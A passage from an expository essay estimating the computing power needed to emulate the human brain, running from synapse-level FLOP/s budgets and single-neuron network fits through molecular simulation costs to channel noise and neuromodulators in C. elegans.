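Much of learning is slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appear or disappear over two weeks. A program could use a million operations for each such change without noticeably increasing the total computation.

Changes in the strength of existing synapses are more frequent. Classic Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the method used to train most artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly erase old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that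 it takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse.

He allows 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event for learning, the same as for transmission, but calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses, as it learns.

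Carlsmith expects other kinds of signalling to add little computation. Neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules, spread through the fluid between cells and often affect whole groups of neurons. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but most of their known signals are slower. Like adenosine, these signals may be important to behaviour and still add very little to the computation a model needs.

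Synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning, the three main parts of the budget, therefore each take about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The estimate is accurate to the nearest power of ten at best, so their total has much the same range.

### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's second approach, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process images. In 1988 he estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second, and that the whole brain would need about 10^14.

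Both steps are doubtful. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates where moving objects will be, adapts to different light levels and signals when something expected fails to appear. The scaling factor is also uncertain. According to Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. Recent deep networks that predict the retina's output need much more computation, perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

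Another estimate starts from the visual cortex. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed would take 10^10 FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. He also assumes in this case that the brain devotes 1 percent of its visual cortex to this kind of task, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of all its neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His low and high cases run from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

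The agreement with the mechanistic range isn't strong evidence, because Carlsmith calls the two key inputs, the share of the cortex and the factor of 100, "very made-up". The visual cortex also does much more than sort pictures into categories. Carlsmith therefore gives the functional method less weight and takes it only as a weak sign that his main range isn't far too low.

### The energy ceiling

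The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much information anything can erase with that much power. Setting a bit to zero, whatever it was before, destroys the information about its earlier state. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Dividing 20 watts by this gives about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

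Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the 8-bit result erases about eight bits. An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could therefore do at most about 10^21 such operations per second. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits in today's chips, which also erase many intermediate results.

But the limit applies to erasing bits, and a computation doesn't always have to erase them. In theory, a reversible computer could do any calculation while erasing very few bits, though it would need some extra steps and memory. The brain might also do something that uses little energy but takes a lot of computation to simulate. A glass of water at room temperature uses no power, yet calculating the path of every molecule in it would overwhelm any computer. The ceiling therefore doesn't limit how much computation it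 would take to simulate the brain in arbitrary detail, or how much the machine running the simulation could do, since that machine can use more power than the brain.

The ceiling is more useful for estimating how much useful information processing a brain is likely to do. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed were confident that the brain's tasks require far fewer FLOP/s than its maximum number of erasures per second, and measurements of neurons support this view. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. If that were true of the whole brain, it would process roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second. This range is close to the one Carlsmith got by counting synapses, although a bit is not the same as an operation.

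### Enough and required

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10 percent. He stresses that these are personal judgements about an unsettled science, and warns that the experts he spoke to may have been more open to low estimates than neuroscientists in general.

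He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge anyone has seen is the old one across the river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better engineer might manage with 20,000. A single working program can show that an amount of computing power is enough, but showing that it is required means ruling out every program that uses less, including ones nobody has thought of. Claims that the brain needs at least some huge number of FLOP/s are therefore much harder to establish than they look.

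However, nobody has a working program for the whole brain, so Carlsmith's lower numbers are unproven too. They depend on simple neuron models being good enough. If those models aren't good enough, the true figure could be well above 10^17. The best reason to suspect this comes from studies of single neurons.

### A deep network for one neuron

Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, reprints an influential 2021 paper written with Idan Segev and Michael London on how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one cortical neuron. Nobody can record all the inputs to a living neuron, so they used a detailed compartment model of a rat pyramidal cell, a large neuron with long, branching dendrites. They simulated more than 200 hours of random input to its synapses, then trained networks to predict, for each millisecond,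 the voltage in the cell body and whether the neuron would spike.

Beniaguev and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. They counted 0.991 as good enough, which is stricter than it sounds. If a neuron fires once a second, a network with an AUC of 0.991 will on average rank about nine of the other 999 milliseconds above the one with the spike, while a network with an AUC of 0.91 will rank about 90 above it.

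The first network to pass had seven layers of 128 channels each, used the previous 153 milliseconds of input, and had an AUC of 0.9911. The team later found others with five to eight layers that also passed. By contrast, a network with a single hidden unit could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. They let much more current through when the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised, so nearby synapses that are active together can amplify one another. The effect also lasts tens of milliseconds. When the team removed these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer and 43 milliseconds of input was enough.

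Carlsmith calculates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is at least 20,000 times the top of his main range and about twice what an ideal 20-watt computer could do with 8-bit arithmetic. Either the brain is very close to the physical limit, or the network is an inefficient way to reproduce what a neuron does. Others have reached similar totals by assuming that dendrites compute a great deal. Tim Dettmers, for example, estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015.

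Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, tiny neurons that typically have about four dendrites with very few inputs. The cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion neurons. If each needed the seven-layer network, the total would be about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is still very large but no longer above the energy ceiling.

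### Human dendrites

Beniaguev and colleagues modelled a rat neuron, but human neurons are larger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex average 11.6 millimetres in total length, compared with 5.5 in rodents. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the dendrites of a modelled human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes (local surges of voltage) at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. In 2024 Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Beniaguev and Segev, measured a neuron's complexity by how hard it was to fit a deep network to it. Their models of human neurons scored significantly higher than their models of rat neurons.

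In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found a new type of electrical spike in human dendrites, using slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. Ordinary spikes are about the same size however strong the input is. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that the new spikes were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when the input was stronger.

In a computer model, this allowed a dendrite to respond to either of two groups of inputs but not to both together, a function called exclusive or (XOR). XOR is famous in the history of AI because a single standard artificial neuron cannot calculate it. Many researchers had therefore assumed that calculating it takes a network.

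The discovery shows that some neurons can do more than simple models allow, but it doesn't mean that simulating them takes much computation. Three standard artificial neurons can calculate XOR in about ten operations, and a single unit can do it if its response rises and then falls as its input increases. A modeller could add that kind of response to a simulated dendritic branch with very few extra operations.

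Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a more general argument that dendrites add little computation. A dendritic tree can combine its inputs in only a limited number of places, because each branch point joins branches that have already collected their own inputs. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation, and applying a threshold or similar response takes ten. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,010 operations per time step. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own response, raises this to only 1,120. Even with a separate response for every input, the neuron would need only about 11 times as many operations as one without dendrites.

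This argument is weaker when combined with Carlsmith's way of counting synapses. He counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives, which may be once a second or less. If the branches have to be updated every millisecond, adding 100 of them to each neuron could increase the total computation a hundredfold. The argument also assumes that branches have little influence on one another, but spikes can travel back from the cell body into the dendrites.

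### Why the fitted network is a poor measure of cost

Beniaguev and colleagues noted that their network gave only an upper bound, since a smaller network might perform as well. The bound turned out to be very loose, although they had suspected it might be fairly tight.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, fitted a different kind of model to the same data. The seven-layer network has no memory, so every millisecond it has to work out the neuron's state again from the recent inputs. A real neuron carries its state forward in its voltages and chemical concentrations. The new model, called the ELM neuron, does something similar with about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. In its basic form, each unit follows this rule:

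m(t) = λ m(t − 1) + (1 − λ) F(s(t), m(t − 1)),  where λ = e^(−Δt/τ)

The new value of the memory, m(t), is a weighted average of its old value and an update. A small neural network, F, calculates the update from the current input s and all the memory units. The timescale τ sets how quickly the memory fades. If τ is 25 milliseconds and the time step Δt is one millisecond, the old value gets a weight of about 96 percent.

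The seven-layer network had roughly 10 million adjustable parameters. The ELM neuron passed the same test with about 53,000. A version that first added up neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch might, needed about 8,000, and one with 5,329 still reached an AUC of 0.9915. These models used different methods to imitate the same simulated neuron. The integrate-and-fire neuron that Spieler and colleagues fitted to the data was too simple to do this well, with an AUC of only 0.9117.

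If each of 8,000 parameters takes about two operations per millisecond, a neuron needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s. That is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, or 3 × 10^17 for the cerebral cortex alone. Carlsmith very loosely estimated that the original compartment model would need 10^24 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The computation needed to reproduce the same neuron's output has therefore fallen about a millionfold, first with the deep network and then with the ELM neuron. The latest figure is still somewhat above Carlsmith's range, so his upper limit may be too low to account for dendrites, but probably by a factor of about ten rather than 10,000.

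The size of a fitted network also depends on choices unrelated to the neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a similar network with only four layers but 31 million parameters, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. The required accuracy matters too. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network could explain 94 percent of the variation in a detailed neuron model's average firing rate, but they did not try to predict the timing of each spike.

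The timing precision a model needs may differ from one brain region to another. Some circuits, such as those that barn owls use to locate sounds, depend on timing differences of much less than a millisecond. In the cortex, though, molecular noise shifts the timing of spikes, so Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard would allow a less exact model.

The brain's signalling could also take more computation than these models suggest. All of them imitate a simulated neuron, which may itself leave out something important. They also reproduce only the neuron's output while its synapses aren't changing. Beniaguev points out that learning seems to depend on the concentration of calcium at each synapse, which depends on the shape of the dendrite and on which nearby synapses are active. An ELM neuron doesn't represent these concentrations. If a model had to update the calcium level at all 10^14 to 10^15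 synapses every millisecond, with ten operations each time, it would need 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Calcium mostly just decays between spikes, so a more efficient program might need less computation by calculating the decay over the whole gap in one step.

Fitting one neuron at a time cannot show whether complicated neurons are worth the extra computation. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes networks of ELM neurons in which researchers can change each neuron's complexity without changing its number of connections. Researchers can use such networks to find out when a task benefits from complicated neurons and when simpler ones do just as well.

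### Computers in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote his report, a $10,000 graphics chip could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can now do roughly 5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. In arithmetic speed alone, one of these chips has several times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and 20 of the 72 in a standard rack would reach the top of his range.

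Running the 8,000-parameter ELM neuron for every neuron in the brain would take about 400 chips. The seven-layer network would take about 400,000, comparable to the number in the largest AI data centres. These estimates are optimistic, because neuron simulators often use 32-bit arithmetic, which the same chip does about 60 times more slowly. At that precision, even 10^17 FLOP/s would take more than a thousand chips. The estimates also assume that the chips run at peak speed, but limits on memory and communication usually keep brain simulations well below it.

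## What it would cost to simulate the brain's molecules

Models of electrical signalling reduce most of the brain's chemistry to a few numbers per synapse. A model that tracked the chemistry would need far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at most levels of their eleven-level scale. Each FLOP/s figure in this table is the product of the three columns before it. The last column gives the time needed to simulate one second of brain activity at 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific supercomputers.

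| Level | Items tracked | Operations per item per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information processing | Perhaps 100–1,000 modules | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2. Brain regions | 10^7 connections | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 1 millisecond |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 1 second |
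| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 3 hours |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 4 months |
| 7. Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 3 years |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 30 years |
| 9. Locations of complexes | 10^21 states and locations | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 30,000 years |
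| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^17 years |
| 11. Quantum interactions | Up to about 10^26 atoms | ? | 10^13–10^20 | ? | ? |

The estimate of 10^18 for spiking neurons should be 10^19, as Carlsmith noticed. Sandberg and Bostrom call all these estimates "quite debatable", and a factor of ten hardly matters when the estimates span such a wide range.

Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the links between chips now limit mammal-sized models of neurons more than processing speed does. At the molecular levels, speed is the bigger problem. Level 7 needs 10^7 terabytes of memory, which would fill about 35 million of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Running it in real time with 32-bit arithmetic would take about a trillion chips.

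The largest jump comes at level 10:

10^25 molecules × 10^3 operations × 10^15 steps per second = 10^43 FLOP/s

A computer running at 10^18 FLOP/s would take more than 20 million times the age of the universe to simulate one second of the brain's molecular activity. Better conventional chips would not be enough. Even a computer that erased only one bit per operation and released no more heat than Landauer's minimum would need about 3 × 10^22 joules to simulate that second, which is about 50 years of the world's current energy use.

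Between levels 5 and 10, the number of steps per second grows by a factor of 10^11 and the number of items by 10^10. The steps are so short because the atoms in a molecule can vibrate once every ten femtoseconds (10^-14 seconds), and a model that follows them needs several steps per vibration. Most of the items are water molecules, which make up about three quarters of the brain's weight and number roughly 4 × 10^25. Level 10 is meant to represent the random behaviour of single molecules, but a model can do that without simulating either the water or the vibrations.

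### Four ways to simulate chemistry

Molecular dynamics requires the most computation of the four main methods. The program stores the position and velocity of every atom, calculates the forces between them, and moves each atom a tiny distance according to Newton's laws. It repeats this for every femtosecond or two of simulated time. Standard versions leave out the electrons, so they cannot simulate chemical bonds forming or breaking.

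Researchers can speed up simulations by merging atoms into beads. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) used a scheme called Martini, in which one bead stands for up to four atoms and their attached hydrogens, or for four molecules of water. The simulations run about a thousand times faster but cannot show some of the changes in how a protein folds.

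Particle-based methods represent each molecule of interest as a single point, leaving out the water and the individual atoms. Each point takes random steps, as if water were jostling it, and two points that meet react with a set probability. A typical protein diffuses about 8 nanometres in a microsecond, a little more than its own width, so steps of a microsecond, a billion times as long as a femtosecond, are often short enough. These methods leave out the shapes and internal movements of molecules. They also need reaction rates from experiments, whereas molecular dynamics could in principle predict many of those rates from the forces between atoms.

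The physicist Daniel Gillespie published a cheaper method in the 1970s. It ignores where the molecules are and keeps only a count of each kind, assuming that they are well mixed. Instead of moving forward in fixed steps, the program jumps straight to the next reaction. If a is the total rate of all possible reactions and r is a random number between 0 and 1, the waiting time is:

τ = ln(1/r) / a

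Suppose a patch of membrane has 20 open ion channels, which each close at a rate of 100 per second, and 80 closed ones, which each open at a rate of 5 per second. The total rate is 20 × 100 + 80 × 5 = 2,400 per second, so the next event is on average 0.4 milliseconds away. The program draws a waiting time, then picks a closing with probability 2,000/2,400 or an opening with probability 400/2,400. It updates the counts and repeats. This method gives exactly the right statistics for well-mixed chemicals. Researchers can restore some of the geometry by dividing a cell into small cubes and treating a molecule's jump from one cube to the next as another kind of event.

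The cost of Gillespie's method grows with the number of events. Concentration equations avoid this by treating the number of molecules as a smooth quantity. For the same channels, if p is the fraction that are open, the equation is:

dp/dt = 5(1 − p) − 100p

The fraction of open channels settles at p = 5/105, or 4.8 percent. For ten million channels, the fraction varies randomly by only about 0.1 percent of this value, and the equation takes no more work to solve than it does for a hundred. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations of this kind for ion channels. But with a hundred channels, the equation gives a constant 4.8 open channels, while the real number keeps changing and is often as low as 2 or as high as 7.

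Such small numbers are common in the brain. A resting neuron has a free calcium concentration of about 100 nanomoles per litre, which amounts to about six free calcium ions in a dendritic spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres. To capture the randomness there, a modeller has to use one of the methods that need more computation, or add noise to the equation.

The table's estimates for levels 6 and 7, which use concentrations, are probably higher than necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the program updates every concentration 10,000 times per second, but many protein concentrations change over seconds or hours. Updating the concentrations ten times per second would reduce the level 7 estimate from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom also say that algorithmic shortcuts might drastically lower the requirements.

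### Simulated bacteria

The most complete molecular simulations so far are of bacteria, and they mix several of these methods. The 2012 model of *Mycoplasma genitalium* by Karr, Covert and their colleagues had 28 submodels that used different kinds of mathematics. According to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, a report on a contest to estimate the parameters of a modified version, the submodel for reading genes used random events. The one for metabolism used flux balance analysis, which finds reaction rates that balance one another. The submodels ran separately for each simulated second and communicated through 16 shared variables.

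This simulation required little computation. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports a running time of ten hours for one cell division, about as long as the real cell takes. The version used in the contest took roughly a day on one processor core. However, the model did not represent its molecules' positions realistically in three dimensions.

Much of the later work uses JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute created by stripping another species' genome down to 493 genes. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (Thornburg, Melo and colleagues, 2019) began with the reactions that copy and read its genes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026), the same group simulated the bacterium in three dimensions from birth until it divided in two.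 They combined models of its metabolism, its growing membrane and its chromosome, which moved like a chain buffeted by water. The combined model reproduced measurements such as how long RNA molecules last and how many ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) the cell contains.

The real cell takes 105 minutes to divide, and Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that the simulated cells were within two minutes of that on average. This is impressive, but it wasn't a blind prediction, because the team refined the model by repeatedly comparing it with experiments and used images of real cells to constrain its growth. The model averages over the motions of individual molecules instead of following their atoms, and it leaves out some molecular interactions.

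The team ran the simulation 50 times. According to the Science and Technology Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), each run took two graphics chips four to six days. ScienceBlog identifies the chips as Nvidia A100s, each of which can do about 2 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second with 32-bit numbers. A six-day run therefore took at most about 2 × 10^19 operations.

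Molecular dynamics would require far more computation. Stevens and colleagues modeled the same bacterium with 561 million beads, which represent more than six billion atoms. About 80 percent of the beads were water, and over half of that water was outside the cell. Simulating the cell's full life in steps of 20 femtoseconds, with a thousand operations per bead per step, would take about 2 × 10^29 operations. That is ten billion times as many as the six-day run used, and the simulation would last more than 5,000 years at 10^18 FLOP/s.

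Researchers could not at first run even a short simulation of a whole cell, because their software had trouble with so many particles. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a later model that is half as wide as the real cell, to make it easier to handle, and has 7,193 proteins instead of about 63,000.

The 2026 simulation also allows a rough estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain in similar detail. It ran about 80 times slower than the real cell, so running it in real time would take about 160 A100s, or 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The bacterium is only 400 nanometres across, and a human brain has about 4 × 10^16 times its volume. Scaling up by volume gives 10^32 FLOP/s. This estimate is crude, because brain tissue differs from dividing bacteria and the chips probably ran well below their peak speed. Still, it is based on a working program,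 and it is a hundred billion times lower than the table's estimate for single molecules. Even this lower figure is far beyond any existing computer. At 10^18 FLOP/s, simulating one second of brain activity would take three million years.

### Simulated synapses

Detailed models of synapses are a closer comparison. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski, Mary Kennedy and their colleagues simulated calcium signals in 88 dendritic spines, whose shapes they had reconstructed from electron microscope images of rat brain. They used a particle-based program called MCell to follow molecules as they diffused and reacted. A separate compartment model supplied the voltages. After the team tuned nine parameters to published data, the simulated signals matched the size and timing of those measured in real neurons.

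Such models include only a few of the kinds of protein in a synapse. In 2014 Benjamin Wilhelm, Silvio Rizzoli and their colleagues measured how many copies of various proteins a rat synapse contains and made a still, three-dimensional picture of an average one, with 300,000 proteins on the sending side. To animate it with a particle-based method, a computer might need 100 operations per protein per microsecond, or 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is a little more than one A100 can do. For 300 trillion synapses, the total would be about 10^28 FLOP/s. That is 10^15 times less than the estimate for level 10, even though this model would follow every one of those proteins.

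To build a whole-brain model without simulating the molecules in every synapse, researchers could simulate them in a few synapses and fit a simpler model to the results. Spieler and colleagues did something similar when they fitted a small network to a detailed model of a neuron. This approach would work only if a few variables were enough to predict how a synapse behaves, including how it changes during learning.

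### Counting molecules as processors

Some researchers have estimated the brain's computing power by counting molecules as if each were a small processor. *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (Thagard, 2002) gives good reasons to think that molecules compute. Proteins can act as switches, and enzymes can amplify a signal by activating hundreds of other molecules. In 1997, Marcelo Magnasco proved that chemical reactions can carry out the operations of a Turing machine.

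Thagard's numbers are much weaker than his arguments. He multiplies a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons to get 10^17 proteins. He then supposes that a neuron could influence a million others through hormones, although he says he does not know how to estimate this. Multiplying by that million gives him 10^23 calculations per second.

But a billion times 100 billion is 10^20, so his method should have given 10^26. He also applies the million to every protein, although it is the number of other neurons one neuron might influence. And the multiplication doesn't include how often a protein acts, so "per second" has no basis. Thagard concedes that counting each protein as a processor may not be legitimate. Sandberg and Bostrom included his 10^23 in a table of published estimates anyway, along with a higher number from the physicist Jack Tuszynski.

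Tuszynski (2006) counts the states of microtubules and estimates that each microtubule can store about 100 kilobytes and each neuron about a gigabyte, or 10^19 bytes for ten billion neurons. If the states change about once per nanosecond, the brain performs 10^28 operations per second. He calls this conservative. His estimate does not depend on Penrose and Hameroff's theory, because he thinks microtubules have plenty of computing power even without quantum effects. But the estimate holds only if every possible state stores useful information and every change of state is a step in a calculation. Nobody has shown that neurons use microtubules this way.

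These totals are hard to reconcile with the brain's energy use. Under Landauer's limit, a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erased one bit, Thagard's 10^23 operations per second would require at least 300 watts, the corrected 10^26 at least 300 kilowatts, and Tuszynski's 10^28 at least 30 megawatts. Reversible operations could avoid the limit, but neither Thagard nor Tuszynski argues that proteins or microtubules compute reversibly.

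*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) does discuss the energy limit. Kurian's estimate builds on his group's evidence that molecules in protein fibres can emit ultraviolet light collectively. He uses the speed of this emission to calculate that the fibres in one neuron's axon could perform at most 10^13 operations per second, which would give 10^24 for the whole brain. He argues that some quantum operations lose far less than one bit each, so they could use less energy than Landauer's limit might suggest.

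Errors would still use energy, and Kurian calculates that a brain working at this maximum rate would have to dissipate up to 10^5 watts, 5,000 times what the brain uses. Kurian considers nearly the same power physically sustainable, because over 30 years it would use only about 0.1 percent of the energy in the brain's mass. But that is roughly the fraction of its mass that uranium converts to energy in a nuclear reactor, and the brain's fuel is sugar, which releases far less energy per unit of mass. The estimate is an upper limit on what the fibres could do, so it is not evidence that they come close to it.

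### Why simulating something costs more than it computes

Kurian's estimate also depends on an unusually broad definition of computing. He treats every physical system as a computer and says that most of its operations consist of computing how its own particles move, so even a rock computes by his definition. His estimate is therefore far too high as a measure of how much useful information processing a brain does.

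Estimates of the computation done by all life on Earth differ by up to a factor of a million, depending on how computation is defined. *Life's Energy and Information* cites an estimate of 10^35 bits per second, based on the energy that plants capture from sunlight. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* treats reading one letter of DNA as an operation and gets about 10^39 per second, if cells were reading all their DNA at once. Kurian's figure is 10^41. None of these figures measures how large a computer would have to be to do anything that living things do.

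Simulating a system can take many more operations than the system itself performs. Kurian credits an ordinary spiking neuron with about 10^3 operations per second, but simulating it with a one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 10^6. The gap widens as the simulation becomes more detailed. A bacterial ribosome adds an amino acid to a protein in about a twentieth of a second. There are 20 standard amino acids, so five bits are enough to record which one it added. A molecular dynamics model of the ribosome and the water around it has about 2.5 million atoms. With steps of two femtoseconds and a thousand operations per atom per step, simulating that twentieth of a second would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, nearly all of them used to calculate how atoms jiggle.

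The same is true of machines that people designed. A 100-gram pocket calculator contains about 10^25 atoms. Simulating each atom with a thousand operations per femtosecond would take 10^43 FLOP/s, the same as the table's estimate for the brain. Yet any phone can do the calculator's job, because the answer to a sum does not depend on the path of each atom in the plastic case. A figure like 10^43 therefore reflects the amount of matter and the length of the model's time step, and would be the same for a living brain and a dead one.

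A more useful approach is to count the molecular events that could change what a cell does next. Many protein switches run on ATP, and Kurian gives the energy in the relevant bond as about 0.3 electronvolts, or 5 × 10^-20 joules. Even if the brain used all of its 20 watts to flip these switches, it could flip only about 4 × 10^20 per second. If simulating each flip with Gillespie's method took 100 operations, the total would be 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, close to the table's estimate for electrophysiology.

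This leaves out the many events that use no ATP, such as a calcium ion binding to a protein and drifting off. A program that followed each of these events would need much more computing power. Modellers often replace such rapid back-and-forth reactions with their average, which works as long as the cell also responds to the average.

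## Whether molecular detail changes what a brain does

An emulation doesn't have to simulate the molecules of every process the brain depends on. People lose consciousness within seconds if blood stops reaching the brain, yet a model of a healthy brain doesn't need to simulate the blood supply. Molecular detail is a serious obstacle to emulation only if it affects behaviour and no small set of averages, rates and probabilities can replace it. Many experiments have shown that the brain's chemistry affects behaviour, but far fewer have tested whether a simple summary of that chemistry would be enough.

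### Random release and channel noise

A spike that reaches a synapse may or may not trigger the release of neurotransmitter. The simplest models ignore this randomness and multiply each synapse's strength by its average chance of release. A program that includes it has to draw a random number for every arriving spike. Carlsmith expects this to take little extra computation, because the number of packets of neurotransmitter released seems to follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

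Release also depends on recent use. Many cortical synapses partly run out of packets when spikes arrive in quick succession. If each spike uses half of the remaining packets and the synapse has no time to refill, four spikes in a row will have average effects in the ratio 8:4:2:1. Modellers usually capture this with one or two extra numbers per synapse that they need to update only when a spike arrives.

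Ion channels open and close at random. A large neuron has so many that the randomness mostly averages out, but a thin axon has few. In 2005 Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated that in an axon less than about 0.1 micrometres wide, a single sodium channel opening by chance could set off a spike. The thinnest axons in real brains are about that width, so this noise may keep axons from being any thinner.

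The same year, Alan Dorval and John White showed that channel noise can change what a neuron does. They studied cells from the entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. The voltage of these cells normally oscillates several times a second just below the threshold for firing. Dorval and White blocked one kind of sodium current with a drug, then used a computer to inject the current that the blocked channels would have carried. The oscillations returned when the computer simulated channels opening at random, but not when it used their smooth average. A model of these cells therefore needs the noise. But a laboratory computer was able to simulate the noisy channels in real time, well enough for a living neuron to behave normally again.

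Noise matters less when a neuron's input keeps changing. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into rat cortical neurons. Spike timing drifted from one repetition to the next when the current was constant, but stayed consistent to within about a millisecond when the current fluctuated, as natural input does.

### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

Neuromodulators typically act for seconds or minutes, and the worm *C. elegans* relies heavily on one of them to steer by smell. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes a 2026 study by Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues at MIT, who recorded more than 100 of the worm's 302 neurons as it steered. To change direction, the worm reverses, turns and moves forward again, while ten neurons become active in a regular order. Once it starts reversing,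 a neuron called RIM releases tyramine, the worm's equivalent of noradrenaline. Removing RIM's tyramine largely disrupted both the sequence and the steering.

A model with perfect wiring but no tyramine would presumably fail at this everyday task. Adding tyramine might only require tracking one more concentration and including a rule for how each neuron responds to it. Neuropeptides are harder to add because there are so many of them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, a draft map by Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, combines data on which neurons make each peptide and which have matching receptors. By OpenWorm's count, the map contains 31,479 interactions, compared with about 5,000 chemical synapses, and only 5 percent of it overlaps with the synaptic wiring.

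OpenWorm is a project to simulate the whole worm. OpenWorm's *DD006* (2026), a design proposal, would add these peptides as a slow layer on top of the synapses. In its equations, P is the peptide concentration at a neuron, R is the fraction of receptors that are active, and g is how easily current flows through a type of ion channel:

dR/dt = k_on P(1 − R) − k_off R

g = g₀(1 + mR)

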